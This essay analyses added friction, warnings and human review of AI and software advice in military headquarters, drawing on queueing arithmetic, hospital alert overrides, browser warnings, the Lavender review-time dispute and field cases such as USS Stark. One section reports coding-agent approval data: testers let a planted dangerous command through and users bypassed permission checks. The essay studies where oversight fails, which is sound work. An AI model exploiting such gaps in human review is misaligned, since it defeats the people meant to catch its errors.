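The least realistic assumption is that reviewers work at a constant pace as the queue grows. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, players nearly halved their time per puzzle when they could see a timer. Officers who sped up in the same way would shorten the queue by checking less carefully, and a commander who watched only the waiting time would not notice the drop in care.

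If two reviewers shared the queue, the average time would be under four minutes even with 30 seconds added to every item. A step that causes little delay in a well-staffed headquarters can therefore create a serious backlog in one with fewer staff.

Delay also depends on the meeting schedule. NDU Press (2021) describes a traditional headquarters day with morning and evening updates for the commander and meetings on effects and targeting. Spending an extra half minute on an item for the evening meeting causes a delay only if the item misses the meeting and has to wait for the next one. Some of these waits may be unnecessary. An article in Small Wars Journal observes that units tend to believe they need a full and rigid schedule of meetings. A headquarters that wants to act sooner might save more time by cancelling a meeting than by removing a check.

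### When the step is worth its delay

The U.S. Marine Corps calls uncertainty and time the twin problems of a command system. An added check spends time to reduce uncertainty, and a simple test shows when the exchange is worth making:

> the step pays if p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, r is the share of those errors that the step prevents, L is the loss from acting on one such error, and C is the loss from the delay each time someone does the step.

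Suppose that 5 per cent of the advice is wrong and the step prevents 40 per cent of the errors. It then prevents one error in every 50 uses (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02). At 30 seconds a use, 50 uses take 25 minutes, so the step is worthwhile if acting on one piece of wrong advice would do more harm than a 25-minute delay. That is clearly true if the error would be a strike on a school, but not if it would be sending a drone to photograph the wrong road for ten minutes.

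The result depends heavily on r, the share of errors caught. In the earlier example of how designs fail, only 18 per cent of errors were caught in the end, and using that value raises the break-even point from 25 minutes to 56. If officers click through the step without thinking, r is close to zero and even a short delay wastes time.

The 25-minute figure also applies only if nobody else is waiting. In the busy cell above, 30 seconds on every item added 75 minutes to the average item's time in the system. Fifty uses would then add more than 60 hours of delay, spread over many items. If the step applied to only one item in ten, each use would add about 14 minutes of delay across all items, and 50 uses would add about 11 hours. Selective friction therefore causes less delay per use, even if the software picks the items at random. Picking those most likely to be wrong would also catch more errors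 for the same delay.

The test leaves out correct advice that the step leads officers to reject. If they rejected 5 per cent of it, roughly the loss suggested by Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the step would prevent two bad actions and almost five good ones in every 100 uses. Even if it caused no delay, it would be worthwhile only if a bad action did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. A planned strike in a city could easily meet that condition, but missile defence probably couldn't.

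A commander rarely knows p, and the harm done by each minute of delay varies. Waiting ten minutes may do no harm when the target is a bunker, but it may mean missing a launcher whose crew is about to drive away. The test is better for comparing kinds of decision than for settling a particular one.

### The case for speed

Commanders have strong reasons to resist any added step. A mobile target may be in view only briefly, and the aircraft overhead may have only minutes of fuel left. As the table shows, the delay can be much longer than the 30 seconds spent on that target, because the target may already have waited an hour behind other checks.

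Troops under fire have an even stronger claim, since more of them may die with each minute they wait for support. A headquarters can handle their requests first, but then everything else waits longer. The officer also has less reason to fear a wrong recommendation from the software if the troops themselves report where the fire is coming from.

A command post in the field may have to move at short notice, because an enemy can locate it by its radio signals and shell it. Suppose that the cell in the example stops work for 30 minutes while it moves. Ten more items will be waiting when it starts again. Without the added step, it can review five more items an hour than arrive, so it clears the extra work in about two hours. With 30 seconds added to every item, it can review only about 0.7 more an hour than arrive, and clearing the extra work takes more than 14 hours. A unit that moves twice a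 day would never catch up, even though the same step might have worked well in a permanent headquarters.

### Options that never reach the commander

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, accepts much of this case. Talbert agrees that missile defence and intercepting drone swarms may require machines to act faster than people can, but objects to what happens when staffs apply the same speed to everything else.

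In the "triage trap", software filters out all but one target before the commander sees the options, so the commander can only approve or reject that target. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the alternatives to the recommended target. Teaching a commander in the triage trap to be more sceptical of recommendations would not bring back the missing options.

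A headquarters could make time for a 30-second check by having the software discard a quarter of the items before anyone sees them. With 15 items arriving each hour instead of 20, the average time falls from 87 minutes to between 10 and 11, less than it was before the check was added. That reduction helps explain why a headquarters might do this. The officer would carefully review every item received, and the cell's records would show prompt and conscientious work, but the check cannot catch a mistake among the five items discarded each hour.

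Talbert saw a small version of this while on the team playing the enemy in a training exercise. An AI system was watching hotel cameras for a role-player, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a lower priority and promoted more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's walk only after another sensor suggested that the person had left. The analyst needed a separate source of information and the time to follow it up, so an extra question about each match on the screen would not have helped.

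Talbert's main example from war is less well supported. It relies on reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, spent little time reviewing the targets it proposed. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong, and they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, someone made the important choice before any review, by setting the confidence threshold. That still fits Talbert's wider argument that institutions affect how much judgement people exercise more than screens do.

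Talbert wants doctrine to state when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows users down somewhat. Talbert also proposes checks for irreversible decisions. One person would find a target and another would authorise the strike. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgement, and the person authorising the strike would give a one-sentence reason. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five.

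Hiding the score requires less of the analyst than the forcing function in Swaroop and colleagues' game, because the analyst still sees the recommendation before judging. Talbert reports no trial of any of these checks. Talbert also admits that they need people and time, that staffs under pressure will invent workarounds, and that giving a required reason can become a formality.

In a related argument, Richard Farnell, an Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that staffs who ask a language model directly for the best course of action skip the work of agreeing on the problem, the assumptions and the acceptable risk. Farnell imagines an adversary declaring a three-day exclusion zone around a group of islands. A model could produce technically sound options that reflect one service's assumptions and that the other services misread. Farnell calls this "tempo without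 coherence". This too is an argument rather than a measurement. In a crisis lasting days, a staff could spend an hour agreeing on the question before putting it to the model.

A targeting cell has no such hour. Reading a second option for every target also takes time, and if it takes 30 seconds, the average target again spends 87 minutes in the system. A commander who wants alternatives has to add reviewers, accept fewer targets or choose which targets get a second option.

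## Warnings that are shown and clicked through

Software can help a commander choose which items get a closer look by warning the reviewer only when advice seems doubtful. Most items then go through without delay. But people dismiss a great many soft warnings, for two separate reasons.

Officers may click through a warning for two reasons. One is habituation, in which a person responds less and less to a signal that keeps coming without consequence. An officer who has seen the same box fifty times closes it without taking in the words. The other is a sensible response to warnings that are usually wrong. This officer reads the box, remembers that the last eleven were nuisance alarms, and carries on. Both can produce alarm fatigue, the slower or missing responses that follow many false or unimportant alarms. Counting clicks won't show which one is happening, but they need different remedies.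 A new colour might make the first officer look again, while the second needs warnings that are right more often.

### How many warnings are true

Three numbers determine how often a warning is right. Let b be the share of advice that is wrong, h the hit rate (the share of wrong advice that sets off a warning) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of sound advice that sets one off). Then:

> share of warnings that are true = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

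The fraction of warnings that are true is the number of warnings about wrong advice divided by the number of all warnings. Suppose that 1 per cent of the advice is wrong, and that the software has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 10 are wrong, and the software warns about 9 of them. It also warns about 99 of the 990 sound pieces. The officer therefore sees 108 warnings, of which only 9, or one in twelve, are true, even though the software sounds fairly good.

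| Advice that is wrong (b) | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

If a better language model makes a tenth as many mistakes and the warning software stays the same, the warnings go from being right half the time to being right one time in twelve (first two rows). Catching every error barely improves that (third row), but cutting false alarms to a tenth makes almost half the warnings right (fourth row). The last row describes a fixed notice under every answer that the model can make mistakes. As a warning, it is right only as often as the advice is wrong, and it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

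A warning that is wrong eleven times in twelve can still be worth heeding. In the earlier example, a 30-second check prevents 40 per cent of errors. An officer who checked every item would prevent one error per 250 checks, or about two hours of work, while one who checked only the items with warnings would prevent one per 30 checks, or 15 minutes. Whether dismissing the warning is sensible therefore depends on how much harm the error would do.

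### Drug alerts in hospitals

Judging afterwards whether someone was right to dismiss a warning takes an expert and the full record of the case. Hospitals have done this for prescription alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe because of another drug, an allergy or weak kidneys. The doctor can usually override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about interactions between drugs and gives a pooled estimate that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7).

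The number of those overrides that were mistakes is much less certain. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), covered more kinds of alert and found that experts had judged from 29.4 to 100 per cent of overrides appropriate.

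Two of those 23 studies took place in intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Clinicians overrode about 87 per cent of drug-interaction alerts in one and 92 per cent in the other. The experts judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82 per cent appropriate in the second. Each research team set its own criteria, which may explain part of this gap. Still, the override rates alone would have made the units look much alike.

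The type of alert explains some of the variation. In an American outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the 2020 review includes, clinicians overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 60 per cent of drug-interaction alerts. Experts judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the interaction overrides. Across the review, clinicians often said they overrode an allergy alert because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Many allergy alerts therefore look like nuisance alarms that clinicians were right to dismiss.

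Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest how to interpret differences in override rates between types of alert. If people override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If the rates differ and inappropriate overrides cluster in one type, people may be misjudging that particular danger. Showing fewer alerts of that type could then remove true ones, so stating the severity more clearly might be better. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline, but hardly anyone does this. Of the 22 earlier reviews they examined, only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported inappropriate overrides.

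Alerts that people mostly override can still do some good. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts and similar support reduce medication errors. In the 2020 review, all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides. Some hospitals have tried hard stops instead of alerts that can be overridden.

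The hospital evidence on written reasons, such as the one Talbert proposes for strikes, is the least encouraging for command posts. One of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert is "will monitor". O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that this gives little insight into whether the clinician was tired of alerts. It also commits the clinician to monitoring that may never happen. "Commander aware" could easily become the equivalent entry in command posts.

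### What browser users do with true and false warnings

Web browsers allow a comparison between one kind of warning that is almost always right and another that is often wrong. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tracked 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome over two months. Warnings about malicious software and phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords) came from a list with so few mistakes that the researchers treated its error rate as negligible. Certificate warnings appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, which may mean an attack but often means only that someone set up the site badly.

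| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people were far more likely to click through warnings of a type that was often false. The warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the pattern fits people responding sensibly to experience. It is also the best evidence against the idea that everyone ignores every warning.

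Several things could explain the large gap between the two browsers on certificate warnings. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site with a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one such site and visited a second one nine times would count as clicking through half the warnings in Firefox and nine-tenths in Chrome, for the same behaviour. The repetition may also have made Chrome users pay less attention to the warnings. Chrome also didn't let users click through certificate warnings at all on some important sites. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

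Extra clicks made little difference. Chrome users continued past malicious software and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required an extra click. The number of clicks is therefore unlikely to explain why Chrome users also continued more often past certificate warnings, where Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84 per cent also made the third. A second "Are you sure?" in a targeting tool would probably add time and change few decisions.

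Technical skill did not reliably help either. Firefox users on Linux, a system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8 per cent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 per cent on Windows, even though Linux gives no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suspect that skilled users are more willing to take risks. If so, the staff officers who know the software best may be the most likely to dismiss its warnings.

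Browser warnings have improved since 2013. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, credit better design with getting more people to heed them, though many still don't understand them. Google has also worked on showing fewer warnings. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, describe a Chrome setting that warns users before they open a public site without an encrypted connection. Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly, and the version Google chose as the future default leaves out private networks, where the risk is usually lower. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. A command post could copy this selective friction by showing a warning about an old source once instead of every time the source appears. Each new shift would need to see the warning again, because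 the officer who read it may be off duty.

### How quickly attention fades

Even a correct warning can lose its effect through repetition. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas fell sharply on the second viewing. In a related study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a weaker drop for images of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness, so telling officers to pay attention is unlikely to prevent it.

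Those experiments could not show what happens over days, or whether people make worse decisions as their attention fades. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested both in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days, showing them the same warnings four times a day. Attention fell within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined from day to day. By the fifth day, the scans showed no clear overnight recovery. A night's sleep may therefore restore less of a staff officer's attention to warnings later in a deployment than at the start.

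In the second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks choosing and rating apps on their own phones, using a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and they passed a quiz on the rule before they began. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day. At the start they rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55 per cent.

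Another group saw a warning whose colours, symbols and movements kept changing. Their rate also started at 87 per cent but fell only to 76, so variation prevented about two-thirds of the loss. The benefit lasted all three weeks, and nobody knows how much longer it would have continued. The researchers had prepared 16 designs and introduced new ones every four days. A war can outlast a supply of new designs, and officers may not want a moving warning on a targeting screen.

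This experiment separates the two causes better than most. More than a third of the screens listed a risky permission, and the rule was clear. The share of true warnings did not fall over the weeks, so students had no more reason to think the warnings false at the end than at the start. But they may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, or become bored with the task, so Vance and colleagues cannot attribute the whole decline to habituation.

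Each student saw about 71 screens in three weeks. A cell that reviews 20 items an hour, with warnings as frequent as in the worked example, would see about 26 warnings in a 12-hour shift. One officer handling them all would pass 71 during the third shift.

### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

The newest evidence, and the closest to language-model advice, comes from coding agents. These write and run software on a user's computer, and often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from spring 2026, reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accept 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

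Such a high rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, give an illustrative count from the company in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Out of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, 720 would have interrupted the user with a request for approval. A second AI system reviewed those requests instead and refused seven. If it judged correctly, only about 1 per cent of the interruptions concerned something a user should have stopped, and a user who approved all of them without reading would have been right about 99 per cent of the time.

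To find out what people do with the other 1 per cent, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

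The fall from 17 to 5 per cent within a single session is consistent with habituation, but habituation accounts for only part of the failure. Even if the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning, they would still have let through five in six dangerous commands. They may have expected every request to be harmless, or not understood the command. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise alongside fatigue as a reason users approve things they shouldn't.

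Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with its automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in a poor human score. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. People may take more care with their own files, but the behavior of the company's users in ordinary work suggests that this care has limits. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

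Experience makes people less inclined to approve each step. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A summary of the same study on the wiki jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40 per cent among users with 750 or more sessions. It adds that the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 per cent to about 9. Experienced users seem to stop checking in advance and start watching for trouble. That can work well for code, where they can often undo a mistake, but it would suit a logistics plan better than a strike, which can't be undone.

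Users examined larger decisions much more closely. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single commands. Many of those rejections may reflect preference more than danger, but they show that people were reading before they answered. A staff that can tolerate only a few interruptions might benefit more from one question about a course of action than from twenty about the steps for carrying it out.

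### The dispute over Israeli review times

The best-known claim that officers clicked through AI advice in war concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers. One said they spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked before approving a strike. The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that such systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

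Kahn and colleagues question the first accounts in one footnote, which relies on a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. The footnote doesn't give another figure for how long reviews took. It is a reason to stop treating the 20-second figure as established, but it doesn't show that the reviews were careful.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Neither an army rule that analysts must examine every target nor one officer's memory of 20-second reviews shows how carefully analysts in general checked targets on a busy night. Logs of how long each review lasted and how often reviewers rejected a target would settle much of the dispute.

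Even if the figure of 20 seconds is accurate, the reason for it is unknown. Officers might have grown habituated, decided from experience that the list was usually right, or followed orders to check one detail and move on. In the last case, redesigning the warning would not have helped. Lavender marked people as suspects rather than writing prose, so the dispute is only loosely relevant to how officers treat a language model's summary.

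### Few users, shared responsibility and graver stakes

A browser company can tune a warning on millions of users, but the cell in the example would see only about two true warnings in a 12-hour shift and would need about 23 shifts to collect 50. By then the software might use a different language model with a different error rate. However, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armed forces have unusual control over how people use a system, through testing, doctrine and training. In a small staff, a commander can also sit beside the four people who see the warnings, which no browser company can do, though there may be nobody in so small a group to object when a crew switches an alarm off.

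In a headquarters, several people may handle the same advice. If two reviewers worked independently and each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous items, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if the second took the first one's approval as evidence that an item was safe. Advice with a soft warning may not get a second check, because once an analyst closes the warning, the commander may receive the recommendation with no sign that it was flagged.

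High stakes don't guarantee that officers will pay attention to warnings. In hospitals, where lives are also at stake, clinicians override four out of five drug-interaction alerts. High stakes make each check more valuable, but they don't make false alarms less tiresome. A doctor may also see the patient react badly within hours, whereas an officer who dismisses a true warning about a strike may never learn of the mistake. Habituation grows when, as far as the officer can tell, no warning has had any consequence.

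Commanders may meanwhile be reassured that a person confirmed each item. Kahn warns that a "human-in-the-loop" can create a false sense of security, and notes that the US Navy sometimes wants less human intervention. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch and watch the sequence closely, because the computer flies the launch more safely. The Navy can tell its pilots to do this because it knows how the computer performs in a launch. A commander who relies on officers to confirm a language model's advice would need to know how often they catch its mistakes, and can't learn that from the number of boxes they have clicked.

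## Alarms switched off and software worked around in the field

An officer who clicks through a warning leaves it in place for the next shift, but other users have switched warnings off or stopped using the software that produces them. Accident investigators and inspectors general have documented such cases, as has the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges new equipment after working units have tried it.

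None of these cases involves a language model, and few involve designs that, strictly speaking, add friction. People got rid of alarms, compulsory tools and rules about which system to use. But like an added question on a screen, each of these interrupted or delayed someone for a benefit that usually came later or went to somebody else.

### The silenced alarm on USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter mistakenly fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a receiver that picked up the radar signals of aircraft and missiles, and could mark an incoming missile on a screen and sound an alarm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the operator at the main console had turned the sound off. He later said the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

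He had understandably switched off a nuisance alarm. The symbol on the screen still worked, but it could help only if someone was looking. Neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning. The Institute suggests that the main operator may have been briefly distracted while answering the tactical action officer, who was running the watch. He could have heard an alarm even if he was looking away.

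Even without the muting, the alarm might not have sounded, because the Exocet data in the receiver's software may have been faulty or out of date, a problem the Navy admitted. The evidence about the muting is thin. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out, contains no legible mention of the alarm, and the Institute's article does not identify who received the operator's explanation.

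The legible findings describe many other missed chances, so it would be wrong to call the muted alarm the cause of the disaster. Six minutes before the first missile hit, a radar operator asked permission to radio a warning to the aircraft, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait." The technician who ran the ship's last-ditch anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet, and the post of weapons control officer was vacant when the fighter began its attack run. A lookout's warning of an incoming missile reached a sailor on the phones in the combat information centre, the ship's command post, but not the tactical action officer a few steps away.

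The watch also had reason to expect the flight to be harmless. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. As the fighter approached, the crew were preparing to collect data for a report that headquarters required after such encounters.

The Navy relieved the captain and two senior officers, Time reports. The captain and the weapons officer later received reprimands and left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Neither the Institute's article nor the legible parts of the findings mention anyone objecting to the silenced alarm before the attack. The ship was on routine patrol with a third of its crew on watch, so the operator was not reacting to the pace of combat.

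### Alarms on merchant ships

Officers on merchant ships also silence alarms, even though they are not in combat. Most large ships now navigate with electronic charts, which can sound an alarm when the ship is heading for shallow water. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) and its Danish counterpart interviewed 155 users of these charts and watched crews at work on 31 ships in 2018. Investigations of groundings since 2008 had repeatedly found that officers did not use the charts as the designers intended, which prompted the study.

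The joint study, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, discusses disabled alarms and unsuitable safety settings. Riviera's *ECDIS shortcomings cause unsafe navigation and ship groundings* sums up the finding on safety alerts as "widely ignored". Users neglected the alerts, which interrupted their watch, but relied on seeing the ship's position in real time, which helped them throughout it. They considered this the electronic charts' biggest contribution to safety.

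An alarm can also be useless while switched on. A ship's officer has to choose a safety contour, the depth line at which the chart treats water as dangerous. If the line is too deep, the alarm sounds constantly in coastal waters, and if it is too shallow, the alarm sounds too late. *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, found that officers apply such settings inconsistently. A command post that could adjust how doubtful AI advice must be before a warning appears would face the same problem. An officer could leave warnings on but set the threshold so high that none appeared.

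The charts also show the positions that other ships broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and how close each ship is calculated to pass. Some officers took these figures at face value when judging the risk of collision. The investigators think this happened because the data were generally accurate and users no longer thought about where the data came from. One cruise-ship officer said, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should." A staff that reads a model's usually correct summary every morning without opening the reports behind it could develop the same habit.

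The bridge watch alarm is closer to a friction-adding design. If the officer doesn't press a button or otherwise show that they are awake every few minutes, an alarm sounds and eventually calls for help. International rules require both this device and a dedicated lookout at night. In a leaflet for shipowners, MAIB (2023) warned that crews in the accidents it had examined had often got around both. Pressing the button takes about a second, so people may bypass even a very quick compulsory step when they are alone at night and nobody else can see the switch.

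Fatigue and alcohol also played a part in those accidents. An exhausted officer needs the watch alarm most but may also be the most likely to switch it off. MAIB responded by urging owners to review how their crews use the lookout and the alarm.

### False Maydays in friendly-force software

The operator on Stark silenced a suspect alarm, but soldiers testing a new version of Joint Battle Command-Platform in a 2014 American exercise checked every alert. The system shows friendly units on a map and carries messages between vehicles and headquarters, including Mayday calls from units that need immediate help.

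DOT&E's *Joint Battle Command* (2015) reports 930 Maydays during the test, all false and all generated by the software without the operators' knowledge. They made up 97 per cent of the messages in their category, which also included 31 requests for medical evacuation. The false alerts put as many as 50 icons on the map at once, hiding real information until someone cleared them.

Soldiers could not tell whether a Mayday was real, so they had to contact each sender and ask. Ignoring all 930 would have been correct because every one was false, but a real Mayday could have meant that a unit was about to be overrun. DOT&E found that soldiers lost confidence in the system, but it does not report how long the checks took or whether soldiers became slower to make them, so the test neither confirms nor rules out alarm fatigue.

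They could ask the supposed sender, who knew the truth, whereas staff reading a language model's advice may have nobody to ask. Many of the software's other mistakes were also obvious, such as stationary command posts that appeared to cross the map at up to 200 kilometres an hour. Soldiers could sometimes see a neighbouring vehicle and knew that its icon was in the wrong place. A false sentence in a well-written summary has no such obvious sign of error.

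The Army's program office tried two software patches. One was meant to reduce the number of false Maydays, and the other required two steps to send a Mayday so that nobody could send one by accident. In the next exercise, soldiers reported sending none on purpose, but false ones kept appearing. The software was producing them by itself, so the two-step requirement did not stop them, and in a real emergency it would have delayed a soldier under fire.

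This time, testers noticed the problem before the Army fielded the version widely. The Army withheld full release and gave the software to one brigade, with conditions. In another test in June 2015, DOT&E recorded only five false Maydays, which units could manage with their own procedures. The previous version had produced none in its 2013 test, so an update had introduced the fault.

### The intelligence system that analysts left

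The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was the U.S. Army's main system for combining intelligence reports. Analysts used it in Afghanistan to trace insurgent networks and work out where roadside bombs were likely to be. Some units disliked it so much that they asked for a competing product, and others used office software instead.

An updated version failed its main test in 2012. Most of the reports were secret, but the tools for combining them sat in a separate top-secret area behind barbed wire and guarded entrances. DOT&E found that moving people and data across this barrier slowed work so much that the system was not effective. Server restarts and other failures also interrupted important tasks about every eight hours. An earlier laboratory trial missed the barrier problem because a single secured door connected the two areas in the laboratory.

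After a test, the Army removed the top-secret area from the version it sent to units, which eliminated a security step but also some automated analysis. A later version handled the problem better by putting the tools on both sides of the security barrier. The 2012 result is also a reason for caution about laboratory studies of forcing functions, because a step that takes seconds at a desk may take far longer in a real headquarters.

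Meanwhile, units in Afghanistan were asking for software from Palantir, the company that now builds Maven. The Washington Times (2012) reports that two members of Congress counted at least 13 deploying units that had asked for commercial alternatives. One special operations task force complained that it could not efficiently get intelligence in real time. The Army agreed that the need was genuine but returned the request "without action" and sent more DCGS-A equipment. Other units bypassed the Army and appealed to Pentagon offices that could approve the purchase.

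Intelligence officials who used Palantir found it significantly easier to use, according to Route Fifty (2015). Pentagon officials objected that Palantir could not do everything DCGS-A did, such as analysing drone footage. The dispute was also about money and contracts. Critics accused the Army of manipulating a test report to play down Palantir's performance, but an investigation cleared the Army of wrongdoing, Inside Defense reports. The units' requests are good evidence of frustration, but they do not show that Palantir's conclusions were more accurate.

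The Blaze's *Internal Army report lists serious failures in Pentagon's software system* quotes an Army lessons-learned report on soldiers who lost a diagram of an insurgent network in a system failure after working on it for more than ten hours. Afterwards, some analysts drew their diagrams in PowerPoint, which was already on their computers. The Blaze is a partisan outlet, but the Pentagon's own testers saw similar behaviour.

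DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes a two-week exercise in May 2015 with an improved version of the system. The Army ordered the test brigade to use a tool for requesting coverage from drones and other sensors. Staff said that a request took more than an hour with the tool and only minutes with an Excel spreadsheet and chat, so they went back to the spreadsheet. Some also said they could not see the tool's advantages. It was supposed to gather everyone's requests and pass them to whoever controlled the sensors, but it did not yet connect to the system that coordinated sensors across the services.

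Analysts who handled reports from human sources had a different complaint. Their tool failed during the pilot phase, and two incidents destroyed about 130 hours of work. They asked permission to use other software, and the test team agreed. This was effectively a waiver, and because of it the testers knew which tool the analysts had stopped using and why.

The pace of fighting most clearly affected the battalions, which were closest to the mock battle. Their staffs said they could hardly update DCGS-A while following the fight. Some analysts tracked the battle with pencil and paper and entered the data afterward. The brigade commander was enthusiastic about the system, which reduced days or weeks of work to hours. But a picture that depends on battalion updates will be out of date during the battle if the battalions enter them afterward. A language model summarising the database during the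 fight would have missed whatever was still on paper, even if a forcing function had made the reader examine its summary carefully.

Some of the frustration was avoidable. Battalion analysts complained that it took hours to make their databases match the brigade's. They had chosen a method that they could start at any time but that took two hours, when other methods could do the job in 15 minutes. They also had to search the shared database for changes, because brigade analysts altered their entries without telling them and the software did not highlight the changes. Highlighting them would have made the check faster without removing it.

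In three surveys, users rated the system's usability at an average of 49 to 50 out of 100, while commercial developers consider 70 acceptable. The scores did not rise as users gained experience. DOT&E still judged the system effective because the brigade produced useful intelligence with it. So a good overall verdict on software does not mean that staff still use every compulsory part of it.

The Army eventually chose Palantir, whose software users had favored for its convenience, to build the next part of DCGS-A. DOT&E reported that tests after the contract award did not satisfactorily show that the new product could take in and correlate intelligence data. In its 2023 review, DOT&E found that the Army had still run no operational tests except for cybersecurity, and that the test plan had no method for checking whether the software's analysis matched the data it had imported.

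### Strike details on Signal

Pentagon officials have also bypassed compulsory systems by using their phones. On 15 March 2025, about two hours before American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, details of the strikes appeared in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Defense One (2025) reports that the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, concluded that Defense Secretary Hegseth's part in this broke a department instruction, which bans the use of personal devices for official business and unapproved apps for non-public information. Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

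The chat became public because someone added the editor of The Atlantic by mistake. Approved systems control who can join a conversation and help the department keep required records. Without those safeguards, the editor could read the strike details, and the inspector general had to rely on the magazine's transcript.

Eight officials told investigators that Hegseth had created several Signal groups, according to News From The States. One said the same attack plans had gone to a second group, which Hegseth declined to give any information about. People around the secretary evidently knew of the practice, but it was exposed only when someone accidentally invited an outsider.

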